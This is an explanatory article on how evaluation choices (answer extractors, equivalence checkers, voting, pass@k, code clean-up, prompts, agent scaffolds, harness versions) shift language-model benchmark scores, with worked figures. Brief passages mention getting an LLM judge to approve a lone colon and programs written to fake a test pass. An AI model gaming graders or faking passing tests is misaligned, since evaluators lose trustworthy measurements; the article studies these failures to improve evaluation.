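The gap between the hash-sign rule and a more lenient one was much larger for a smaller model. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K questions with lm-eval version 0.4.12. lm-eval's standard GSM8K task scores each output with both a strict and a flexible filter. Accuracy was 23.2% with the strict filter and 56.6% with the flexible one.

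The model often wrote `#### $18` where the strict filter required `#### 18`. The strict filter found no answer in 617 of the 1,000 responses, but another extractor marked 336 of those (54%) correct, not far below the 61% accuracy on the responses the strict filter could parse. Whether the strict filter found an answer therefore depended mostly on punctuation rather than correctness. Removing dollar signs before comparing answers would not have helped, because the strict filter had already failed to find an answer.

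In a second test, on 200 questions, the score was 57.5% with the flexible filter and 12.0% with the strict one. The strict filter marked 91 answers wrong that the flexible one had marked right, and no answers changed the other way. Singh compared this with the effect of *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Across ten quantised versions of the model, quantisation changed whether the answer was marked right on an average of 28.7% of questions, while changing the filter did so on 45.5%.

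These results come from one small model. Qwen3-8B lost only 2.5 points when the hash-sign rule replaced the last-number rule, so no fixed correction converts a strict score into a flexible one. A paper that reports a GSM8K score from lm-eval needs to name the filter, because a single run produces both scores.

### Is the format part of the task?

Some evaluators use strict extraction on purpose. According to a comment in Oumi's code, the strict rule "also tests the formatting of the model".

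The Open LLM Leaderboard team defended strict scoring of answer format when a user, SandInTheDunes, questioned the low mathematics score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The user had read that the model's answers were correct but counted as invalid. The team replied that the model had not followed the format of the few-shot examples, as it expected good models to do. The user objected that getting the right answer is what counts in practice. The team answered that users need models that can copy a format, for example to write data in a set layout, and that strict scoring exposes models that have overfitted to one format.

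The team has a point, because a program that reads a model's output may fail on an unexpected dollar sign just as an extractor does. But a single score cannot show whether a model failed at mathematics or at formatting, and most readers will assume that a low score on a test called MATH means poor mathematics. The leaderboard also tested instruction following with IFEval, so a model with rigid formatting habits could lose points for them on both tests.

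A strict score combines the two abilities by multiplying them:

$$\text{strict score} = \text{share in the required format} \times \text{accuracy of those answers}.$$

For Singh's 1,000 questions this is 0.383 × 0.606 = 0.232. Reporting that 56.6% of the answers were correct and 38.3% were in the required format is more informative than reporting 23.2% alone. The format rate is useful to readers who need machine-readable output, but those interested in arithmetic can ignore it.

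### Recognising equal answers

After the extractor finds an answer, the harness compares it with the reference. The simplest method compares the two strings after *normalisation*, which removes details that do not affect the value, such as currency signs, spaces and the commas in large numbers. This makes `$18` match 18.

Numerical comparison converts both answers to numbers, so 18.0 matches 18 and 1/2 matches 0.5. It usually allows a small tolerance for rounding. Symbolic comparison handles formulas. A computer algebra program such as SymPy parses both answers as expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero, so $(x+1)^2$ matches $x^2+2x+1$.

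Whether two answers match also depends on their type. The set {1, 3} equals {3, 1}, but the point (1, 3) does not equal (3, 1). *Equivalence checkers* such as Hugging Face's Math-Verify therefore convert each answer into a mathematical object, such as a set, an interval or a matrix, before comparing them.

Whether two answers match can depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 0.5π and 90° in geometry. A checker that compares only the two answers may not have enough information to match them. Similarly, Math-Verify accepts the rounded answer 0.333333 for 1/3, which is reasonable unless the question asked for an exact value.

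### Re-scoring the Open LLM Leaderboard

A few months after the exchange about Qwen2.5, the leaderboard changed its answer checker. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes re-evaluating all 3,751 models then on the leaderboard. They were tested on MATH-Hard, the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH, with five examples in the prompt.

The old method looked for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It then converted the answer with SymPy and compared it with the reference. Each of these steps rejected correct answers:

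| Step | Correct answer | What the old method did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has $\boxed{5}$ cars" | Found no answer |
| Conversion | $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ | Read it as 0 |
| Conversion | $(-\infty, -14) \cup (-3, \infty)$ | Found no answer |
| Comparison | 0.333333, for a reference of 1/3 | Treated them as different |
| Comparison | $k = 1$, for a reference of 1 | Treated them as different |

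Math-Verify marked 61 more problems correct per model on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), where answers are often sets or matrices. In these two subjects, a few models gained nearly 90 points.

The gains varied widely between models, which changed the ranking. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old method could not read. NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking. In the overall ranking, which also counts the other benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

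These results weaken the case for strict scoring, because penalising a model for its format is defensible only if the checker can read answers that follow the format. Models lost some of the credit by ignoring the required sentence, but the equation in the table came from a model that had used the sentence exactly as the examples showed, and the old checker still misread its answer.

Hugging Face's documentation for its answer checker, *Math-Verify*, lists scores of 8.0%, 12.9% and 13.3% under three checkers, with the highest from Math-Verify. The higher score alone is weak evidence that Math-Verify is more accurate, because a checker that accepted every answer would give an even higher score. The documentation doesn't report how many wrong answers Math-Verify accepts.

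### How often checkers make mistakes

Measuring a checker's errors requires answers whose correctness is already known. Huang and colleagues collected model responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each response right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 of the responses. The researchers then tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

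All three had a *precision* above 99%, so almost every answer they accepted was right. Their *recall*, the share of right answers they accepted, averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on one of the harder datasets. Math-Verify's recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only stronger models can solve and that the checkers often misjudge.

This matters for comparisons between models. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, the checker's recall is $r$ and it accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, the measured score is

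$$s = ra + f(1-a).$$

With $f$ close to zero, the score is roughly $ra$. Suppose one model solves 80% of the problems and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers, while a weaker model solves 75% and the checker accepts 98%. The measured scores are 72% and 73.5%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested answer checkers without labels by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break. A checker that rejects such an answer is wrong. Xin also changed some whole-number answers by one, producing wrong answers that a checker should always reject.

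| Checker | Equal forms accepted | Off-by-one answers accepted, from 10,000 up |
|---|---|---|
| String normalisation from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% |
| String, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, set to LaTeX | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, set to plain expressions | 53.8% | 0% |

String normalisation, the simplest checker, ranked first partly because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle. It rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but Xin did not count these rejections against it.

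The SymPy checker never rejected an equivalent form of the reference answer, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of these forms. It accepted some off-by-one answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. For a reference answer of 10,000, that margin is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000, because the margin was then smaller than 1.

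In Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, it accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewritten answers, so a paper that names only the checker leaves out a setting that affects the results. These percentages do not translate directly into benchmark scores, because Xin's test did not use each answer form as often as models do.

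Another option is to ask a language model whether two answers match. A model can handle units and unusual wording, but it can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Other researchers have got such judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

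Combining the two methods works better. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first, then used a model to check only the answers the rules rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. For a small benchmark, a person could check the rejected answers instead.

Equivalence checkers make errors, but they are still a better choice than exact string matching, which Hochlehnert and colleagues also advise against. String matching accepts only identical text, so it would fail on most of the equal forms in Xin's test.

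### One answer, an average or a vote

Evaluators who sample several answers to each question also have to decide how to combine them. The simplest approach is to take one answer, usually with greedy decoding. A second is to sample $k$ answers and average their accuracy, often written avg@k. A third is *maj@k*, also known as majority voting or self-consistency, which takes the most common of the $k$ answers and marks only that one. (Pass@k, which needs just one right answer among the samples, is more common in coding.)

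If $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer to question $i$ and $a_i$ the reference, then over $n$ questions

$$\text{avg@}k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\,y_{ij}=a_i\,], \qquad
\text{maj@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,\text{mode}(y_{i1},\dots,y_{ik})=a_i\,],$$

where the mode is the most common answer. Here is an invented test with four questions and five samples for each:

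| Reference | Sampled answers | First sample | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | Right | 100% | Right |
| 52 | 50, 52, 52, 52, 48 | Wrong | 60% | Right |
| 7 | 9, 7, 7, 9, 7 | Wrong | 60% | Right |
| 120 | 60, 60, 120, 60, 60 | Wrong | 20% | Wrong |
| **Score** | | **25%** | **60%** | **75%** |

The same 20 answers give scores of 25%, 60% and 75%. The 25% is low by chance, since a single sample from this model would score 60% on average. With more samples, avg@k varies less, but its expected value stays the same.

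A majority vote measures how often the model's most common answer is right. Compared with scoring single samples, it raises the score on questions where the right answer is the most common one and lowers it on the others. If a question has only one plausible wrong answer, a vote over five samples is right about 68% of the time when each sample is right 60% of the time, but only about 32% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. When the wrong answers are scattered, as they often are in mathematics, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

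Papers do not always make the method clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that developers used from 1 to 64 samples for the AIME 2024 results they reported as "pass@1", the accuracy of a single attempt. DeepSeek's distilled models were scored with 64 samples, DeepScaleR with 16 and Oat-Zero with 1. These scores all estimate the same quantity, but because the test has only 30 questions, those from few samples are much less precise. A maj@64 score should not be compared with any of them, because it measures the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts.

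Voting also depends on the checker, because the harness must group equivalent answers before counting them. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and a model answers "1/2" twice, "0.5" twice and "2" three times. Four of the seven answers are right, but a harness that compares strings would pick "2" as the winner and mark the question wrong.

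## Settings in coding benchmarks

Many different programs can solve the same problem, so coding benchmarks can't just compare the model's answer with a reference, as a mathematics checker does. Instead, they run the model's program on test cases and usually count it as correct only if it passes them all. The score depends on how many attempts the model gets, how the harness turns its output into a runnable program, and which tests the harness runs. If the model works as an agent, the score also depends on the scaffold.

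### Scoring code by running it

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval and used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. In one problem, the model receives the first line of a function called `incr_list` and a short description asking for a list with every element increased by 1. The model writes the rest of the function, and the harness runs it on inputs with known results. For example, [1, 2, 3] must give [2, 3, 4]. The original benchmark averages 7.7 tests per problem.

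Chen and colleagues also tried BLEU, a measure of how closely a text resembles a reference. Wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones.

A model's code could delete files or connect to other computers, so harnesses run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. They also set a time limit, since a program may loop forever or wait for input. A correct but slow program can exceed the limit on one machine and pass on a faster one.

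### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The evaluator does not know $p$, so must estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples.

Suppose the model writes $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them pass. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ programs. In $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these, every program comes from the $n-c$ that failed. The share of picks with at least one correct program is therefore

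$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems. With $n = 10$ and $c = 3$,

$$\text{pass@}1 = 1 - \frac{7}{10} = 0.30, \qquad \text{pass@}5 = 1 - \frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{21}{252} \approx 0.917.$$

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. This is because each group of $k$ programs is a fair trial of $k$ attempts, and the formula averages over all such groups.

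Putting the measured pass rate, 0.3, into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased estimate, and Chen and colleagues warn against it. For $k=5$ the result is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.832$ instead of 0.917. The formula treats programs as drawn with replacement, so the same failed program can come up twice and waste an attempt.

Pass@k measures how often a user would find a correct program among k samples if they could recognise one, for instance by running the tests. A user without the tests has to choose among the samples another way. Chen and colleagues had a version of Codex write 100 programs per problem. At least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%.

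A large $k$ also magnifies scoring errors, because one wrongly accepted program is enough to count a problem as solved. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows this with a language model that judged code by reading it. The test compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a damaged version on 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. Two thirds of the damaged version's answers were not valid Python.

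| Scoring method | Original model | Damaged model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, pass@1 | 84.1% | 68.1% | 16.0 points |
| Judge, pass@128 | 97.2% | 96.4% | 0.7 points |
| Running the tests, pass@1 | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3 points |
| Running the tests, pass@128 | 44.2% | 28.3% | 15.9 points |

The judge approved 61% of the damaged model's invalid programs, so with 128 attempts it approved at least one program on nearly every problem. Weak tests can cause the same kind of error, but they do reject code that cannot run.

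### Temperature and the number of samples

A higher temperature makes a model's attempts more varied, which can lower pass@1 and raise pass@k. In an invented benchmark with two problems, a model at a low temperature always solves the first problem and never the second, so pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. At a higher temperature, it solves the first problem 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Pass@1 falls to 45%, but pass@10 rises to about 95%.

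Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters scored best at temperature 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *Code Llama* (2023), Meta's report on its code models, describes the same pattern on HumanEval and MBPP.

Too much randomness lowers both pass@1 and pass@5. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports HumanEval scores at seven temperatures for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a *diffusion model*, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. As the temperature rose, pass@5 climbed from 45.7% to 59.6% and then fell to 13.7%, while pass@1 fell from 45.7% to 4.3%.

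Some evaluators try several temperatures and publish the best result for each $k$, as *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) does for its sampled scores. This is reasonable if every model is tested at the same temperatures, but a model tested at only one is at a disadvantage against models tested at several.

As with averaged scores in mathematics, a larger $n$ makes the score more precise without changing its expected value. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that $n$ varies widely between papers, and that one project used 200 samples for open models and 20 for commercial ones. Scores can vary considerably between runs with a single sample per problem. In *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran each of 14 models on HumanEval ten times. In one set of ten runs, Phind-CodeLlama-V2-34B scored from 65.9%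 to 74.4%.

*MultiPL-E* (2022), which translated coding benchmarks into other programming languages, measured 15.5% for the model InCoder on MBPP, while InCoder's developers had reported 19.4%. The paper suggests that the developers' score was inflated because they used one completion per problem instead of 200. But using fewer completions alone would not raise the score on average, so the difference more likely comes from chance, the decoding method or the prompts, which also differed.

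### From the model's text to a program

A base model receives the start of a function and continues it. An instruction-tuned model receives a request and usually replies with a complete function inside a *code fence*, the markers that set code apart from ordinary text, often with an explanation around it. The harness has to turn either kind of output into a program. These are some ways in which a correct solution to the `incr_list` problem can fail:

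| What the model writes | What goes wrong without clean-up |
|---|---|
| The correct function, then half of another one | The unfinished function causes a syntax error |
| The correct function body without its indentation | Python reports an indentation error |
| "Here is the solution:" and a fenced function | The sentence and the fence are not valid Python |
| A function that uses the library NumPy without importing it | Python does not recognise the name |

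Chen and colleagues used stop sequences to prevent extra functions, ending the output at any new line that began with "class", "def", "#", "if" or "print". This works for a base model that is completing one function, but it removes any helper function that the model writes below the main one. If a chat model writes an introductory sentence and then starts its function with "def" on a new line, the harness stops the output before the function begins.

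Harnesses for chat models therefore usually extract the code from its Markdown fences. In Fetanat's test, extraction raised the share of the damaged model's answers that were valid Python from 0.04% to 33.1%.

The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes adding missing indentation at the start of base models' answers, because its absence had caused many errors. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) puts the HumanEval prompt, including any imports, back in front of each completion, then keeps only imports, assignments and definitions. The paper notes that its compile failure rate applies to the cleaned-up program, not the model's raw output.

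The test runner can introduce errors. Fetanat scored the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two runners and got a pass@1 of 31.8% with the first and 33.7% with the second. The first runner could not process the tests for 11 HumanEval problems and scored them as zero. An even earlier runner sometimes loaded a problem's test function without calling it, so wrong programs could pass. Fetanat checked the final runner by confirming that it accepted all 421 reference solutions and rejected programs that returned nothing or were written to fake a pass. Any evaluator can run these checks before testing a model.

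### How much clean-up changes the score

Wen and colleagues applied three repairs to 12,837 failed programs from their HumanEval runs. They corrected the indentation and removed stray statements, cut surplus functions that stopped the program from compiling, and added missing imports. After these repairs, 2,191 of them passed. The runs had produced 22,960 answers (14 models × 10 runs × 164 problems), so these repairs alone raised the average score by about 9.5 percentage points.

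On MBPP, the average gain was 5.4 points. Wen and colleagues also left out one repair at a time, which shows how much the effect depends on the model:

| Model, on HumanEval | All repairs | No indentation repair | No cutting | No added imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.6% | 68.2% | 72.6% | 62.8% |
| Phind-CodeLlama-V2-34B | 71.4% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 66.2% |
| CodeLlama-Python-34B | 54.6% | 44.0% | 47.9% | 47.7% |
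| Phi-1.5 | 40.4% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 31.1% |

GPT-3.5-turbo often left out imports, but its output almost never needed cutting. With all the repairs, it scores about a point higher than Phind's model, but without added imports it scores more than three points lower. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, though Llama 3.1 8B still gained 6.6 points on HumanEval from the same repairs.

Some of these repairs are fairer than others. Removing a code fence or an introductory sentence leaves the program as the model wrote it, and any user would do the same. Adding an import corrects a mistake in the program, so the score then measures the model and the repair tool together. Such a score is useful if the tool is part of the product, but it should not appear next to scores from harnesses that don't make such corrections.

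*dQwen3.5* (2026), a report on diffusion models, re-tested several models with its own harness. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference from the developers' scores was about two points, but two gaps were much larger. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on HumanEval, down from the 57.9% its developers reported, and Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on MBPP, down from 75.9%. The report attributes both gaps to different choices in generation or post-processing. Dream-7B's lead over LLaDA-8B on HumanEval shrank from 22.5 points to 11 in the re-test.

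### What the prompt tells the model

MBPP's problem descriptions do not include the name of the function that the tests call. If the tests call `shared_items` and the model names its function `common_elements`, every test fails. Fetanat ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 257 MBPP problems with and without the name in the prompt, using 128 attempts per problem. The model solved 32 problems (12.5%) at least once without the name and 204 (79.4%) with it.

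Most evaluators provide the function name. *MultiPL-E* adds the first line of the function to the prompt. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* includes three of the tests in the prompt, and these tests also show the model some inputs and their correct results. Solved examples can also show how names relate to tests, but they do not reveal the function name for the new problem unless its tests are also in the prompt.

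The chat template can matter even for models described as base models. The developers of Qwen2.5-Coder published scores without a template in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024). *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a competing family of models, found that the Qwen base models came with a template and did much better when the harness used it:

| Base model | HumanEval, no template | HumanEval, template | MBPP, no template | MBPP, template |
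|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.6% | 72.0% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 64.0% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

The template is the likely cause, because *Seed-Coder* got scores close to the published ones without it. The 32B model scored 65.9% without a template, so a reader who took the 14B model's score from one report and the 32B model's from the other would find the smaller model 17.6 points ahead.

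The effect of few-shot examples on MBPP scores is harder to isolate. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives a standard MBPP score and a 3-shot score for 15 base models. The 3-shot score is lower for every model, by 2.6 to 12.8 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the standard score is 76.9% and the 3-shot score is 68.8%.

The standard MBPP score comes from EvalPlus, a harness that uses a checked subset of the problems, while the 3-shot score probably comes from the original set, which includes badly worded problems. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that examples make models worse at MBPP. The report recommends three examples to steady the scores of a model early in training. *CodeGeeX* (2023) did find that its model scored lower on MBPP with more examples, and suggests that small models cannot make good use of them.

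The requested output format also affects scores. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models with 27 prompts that varied the output format, the role given to the model and the urgency of the request. Some prompts required the code to be inside JSON, which writes each line break as `\n`. Models sometimes doubled the backslash, and unless the harness corrected this, almost no programs passed.

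Even with this correction, some combinations lowered scores more than their separate effects would predict. With JSON, an expert role and moderate urgency together, GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2 points below the predicted score. This was the largest of 40 such results, so chance may have exaggerated it. The reasoning model o3-mini did better with structured formats, so no single format is neutral for all models.

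### Different tests under the same name

A program can pass a few tests and still be wrong, so EvalPlus adds tests to HumanEval and MBPP to create HumanEval+ and MBPP+. According to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), this raises the average number of tests per problem from 10 to 784 for HumanEval and from 3 to 105 for MBPP.

If the old tests stay in place, adding new ones can only lower a model's score on the same answers. The size of the drop varies between models, as *Seed-Coder*'s results for instruction-tuned models show:

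| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench, October 2024 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.7% | 87.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 89.6% | 87.2% | 19.3% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 84.8% | 78.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 80.5% | 23.5% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 83.5% | 78.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 59.8% | 11.5% |

The larger Qwen2.5-Coder model leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval but has no lead on HumanEval+. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so the lead amounts to five problems.

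The set of problems can also differ. The full MBPP collection has 974 problems, but *CodeGeeX* tested on 500 of them, *Seed-Coder* on 399 and *CodeChat-Eval* on 378. Fetanat's 257 come from another version. In *dQwen3.5*, Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on MBPP and 65.1% on MBPP+, even though MBPP+ has more tests per problem. The scores correspond to 312 of 500 problems and 246 of 378, so MBPP+ probably left out many problems that the model had failed.

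LiveCodeBench continually collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, according to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026). An evaluator can then choose a window of dates after a model's training data ends, so that data cannot include the solutions. Overlap with training data is a concern for older benchmarks, and the same paper cites an estimate of 8% to 18% for HumanEval.

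Seed-Coder's reasoning model was trained on LiveCodeBench problems from before August 2024. Its score on those problems would partly measure memory. The window in the table excludes them because it starts two months later, but a model trained in 2026 could have seen every problem in that window. Scores from different LiveCodeBench windows also come from different questions, which may not be equally hard.

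In the table, CodeQwen1.5-7B is 15 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval but 8.5 points behind on LiveCodeBench. Training on problems similar to HumanEval's could explain this, but so could a real difference in skill, since LiveCodeBench's contest problems are harder and longer.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real software projects. The harness applies the model's changes to the project and runs the project's tests. Because these tests were not written for a benchmark, some reject working solutions, for example by checking for a detail that the task description omits. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked, was meant to remove such cases. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that Verified was no longer useful because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

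Removing or repairing faulty tasks changes the score even if the model's answers stay the same. So does leaving out tasks for technical reasons, as OpenAI did when it ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solves 334 of those 477 scores 70.0%, but its score on the full set could be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

### Agents and their scaffolds

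In SWE-bench, the model has to find the relevant code in a large project, edit it and check the edit. At each turn, the model outputs an action, such as a command to run, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the conversation.

The evaluator chooses the scaffold's instructions and tools, and the number of turns and tokens the model may use. The scaffold also needs a method for shortening or dropping parts of the conversation when it gets too long for the model's context window. Internet access is another setting. Epoch AI notes that an agent that can search the web may find a site that has copied the benchmark's problems.

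Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important part of the set-up for agentic tests. It reports that changing only the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. It does not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. On a score of 60%, a relative change of 15% would be 9 points rather than 15.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, provide a more detailed comparison with newer models. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds, which they call harnesses, on 274 office and software tasks. Every run had a limit of 150 turns, and each scaffold kept its own tools and instructions. The score is the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met, with zero for dangerous actions such as disclosing sensitive data. These are the results for five of the models in five of the scaffolds:

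| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 25.9 |

For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst of the seven scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, partly because the model had trouble choosing the right tools in Goose. Each agent attempted each task only once, so chance could account for gaps of a point or two.

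A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 8.7 points ahead of Kimi-K3 in Claude Code but 3 points behind in OpenClaw. Kimi-K3 also scores about 7 points lower in Claude Code than expected from its average and the scaffold's average.

The effect of the scaffold also depends on the scoring rule. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode leads Codex by 1.7 points on the average score, but by 13.5 points when only solutions that meet every requirement count. SWE-bench also gives no credit for partial solutions, so small differences in how reliably an agent finishes its work can have a large effect on the score.

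GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in Nanobot, another of the scaffolds, as in OpenClaw, but completed fewer tasks.

### One scaffold for all models, or the best one for each?

Running every model in the same scaffold removes a large source of differences in scores and makes the test easier for others to repeat. Epoch AI recommends this for comparing models and gives the simple scaffold mini-SWE-agent as an example. To measure what the strongest models can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code, because a basic scaffold may limit a model's performance.

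A shared scaffold can still favor some models over others, however. Qwen3.8-27B would look like a very weak agent if it were tested only in Goose, but it scores more than 60 in four of the other scaffolds. Developers may also train their models to work with their own tools, but there is little sign that this helps on *Harness-Bench*'s 274 tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's own Codex than in five of the other six scaffolds.

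Reporting each model's score with its best scaffold avoids penalising a model for a bad match, but it rewards developers who try more scaffolds. Trying more of them is likely to produce a higher best score, since some will score higher by luck. Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model can also turn into tuning for the benchmark.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gain from choosing a scaffold for each model is luck. OpenCode has the highest average score across the ten models, and picking each model's best scaffold after seeing the results would raise that average by about one point. But when the researchers chose the scaffolds on one set of tasks and tested them on another, the average score changed by no more than 0.14 points either way. Part of the benefit is real, because the share of fully completed tasks still rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

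A common scaffold is therefore the better default for ranking models, provided that it works properly with every model. Running a second common scaffold is a useful check, because a ranking that reverses between scaffolds, as it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, is weak evidence about the models alone. A best-scaffold score is more useful to someone choosing a complete product. To limit the effect of luck on that score, the evaluator should use separate tasks to choose each model's scaffold and try the same number of scaffolds for every model.

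## Harness versions and the software underneath

Most evaluators take their prompts, stop sequences and extractors from a harness such as lm-eval, whose developers change them between releases. The harness runs the model through an *inference engine*, a program such as vLLM or Hugging Face's transformers. A new harness version or a different engine can change a score even if the evaluator types the same command.

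### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard gave LLaMA-65B, the largest model in Meta's LLaMA family, a score of 49% on MMLU. Meta's own paper gave about 64%. The leaderboard used lm-eval, while Meta had adapted the original MMLU code from the University of California, Berkeley. To find the cause, Hugging Face tested eight models with both programs and with HELM. All three used the same questions and five examples per prompt, but they differed in other ways:

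| | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Question:" before the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | No | No | Yes |
| Basis of the score | Probabilities of the four letters | The letter the model writes | Probabilities of each letter plus its answer text |

One question is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's reputation. The original code compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. HELM has the model generate an answer and checks whether it is "A". lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full text of all four answers, letter included, such as "A. It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism".

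| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B scored 3.9 points higher than LLaMA-65B in lm-eval, but 6.6 points lower in HELM and 7.8 points lower with the original code. Someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with lm-eval would have concluded that the training had failed.

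Scores from HELM and the original code were within 2.5 points of each other for every model, even though HELM requires the model to write an answer and the original code only compares probabilities. With five examples to follow, the models probably wrote a letter almost every time.

The lm-eval scores are also closer together, ranging from 33% to 53% instead of 25% to 64%. The three weakest models scored higher under lm-eval, probably because they could pick a likely answer by its text but not by its letter, as in the comparison of cloze and multiple-choice scores.

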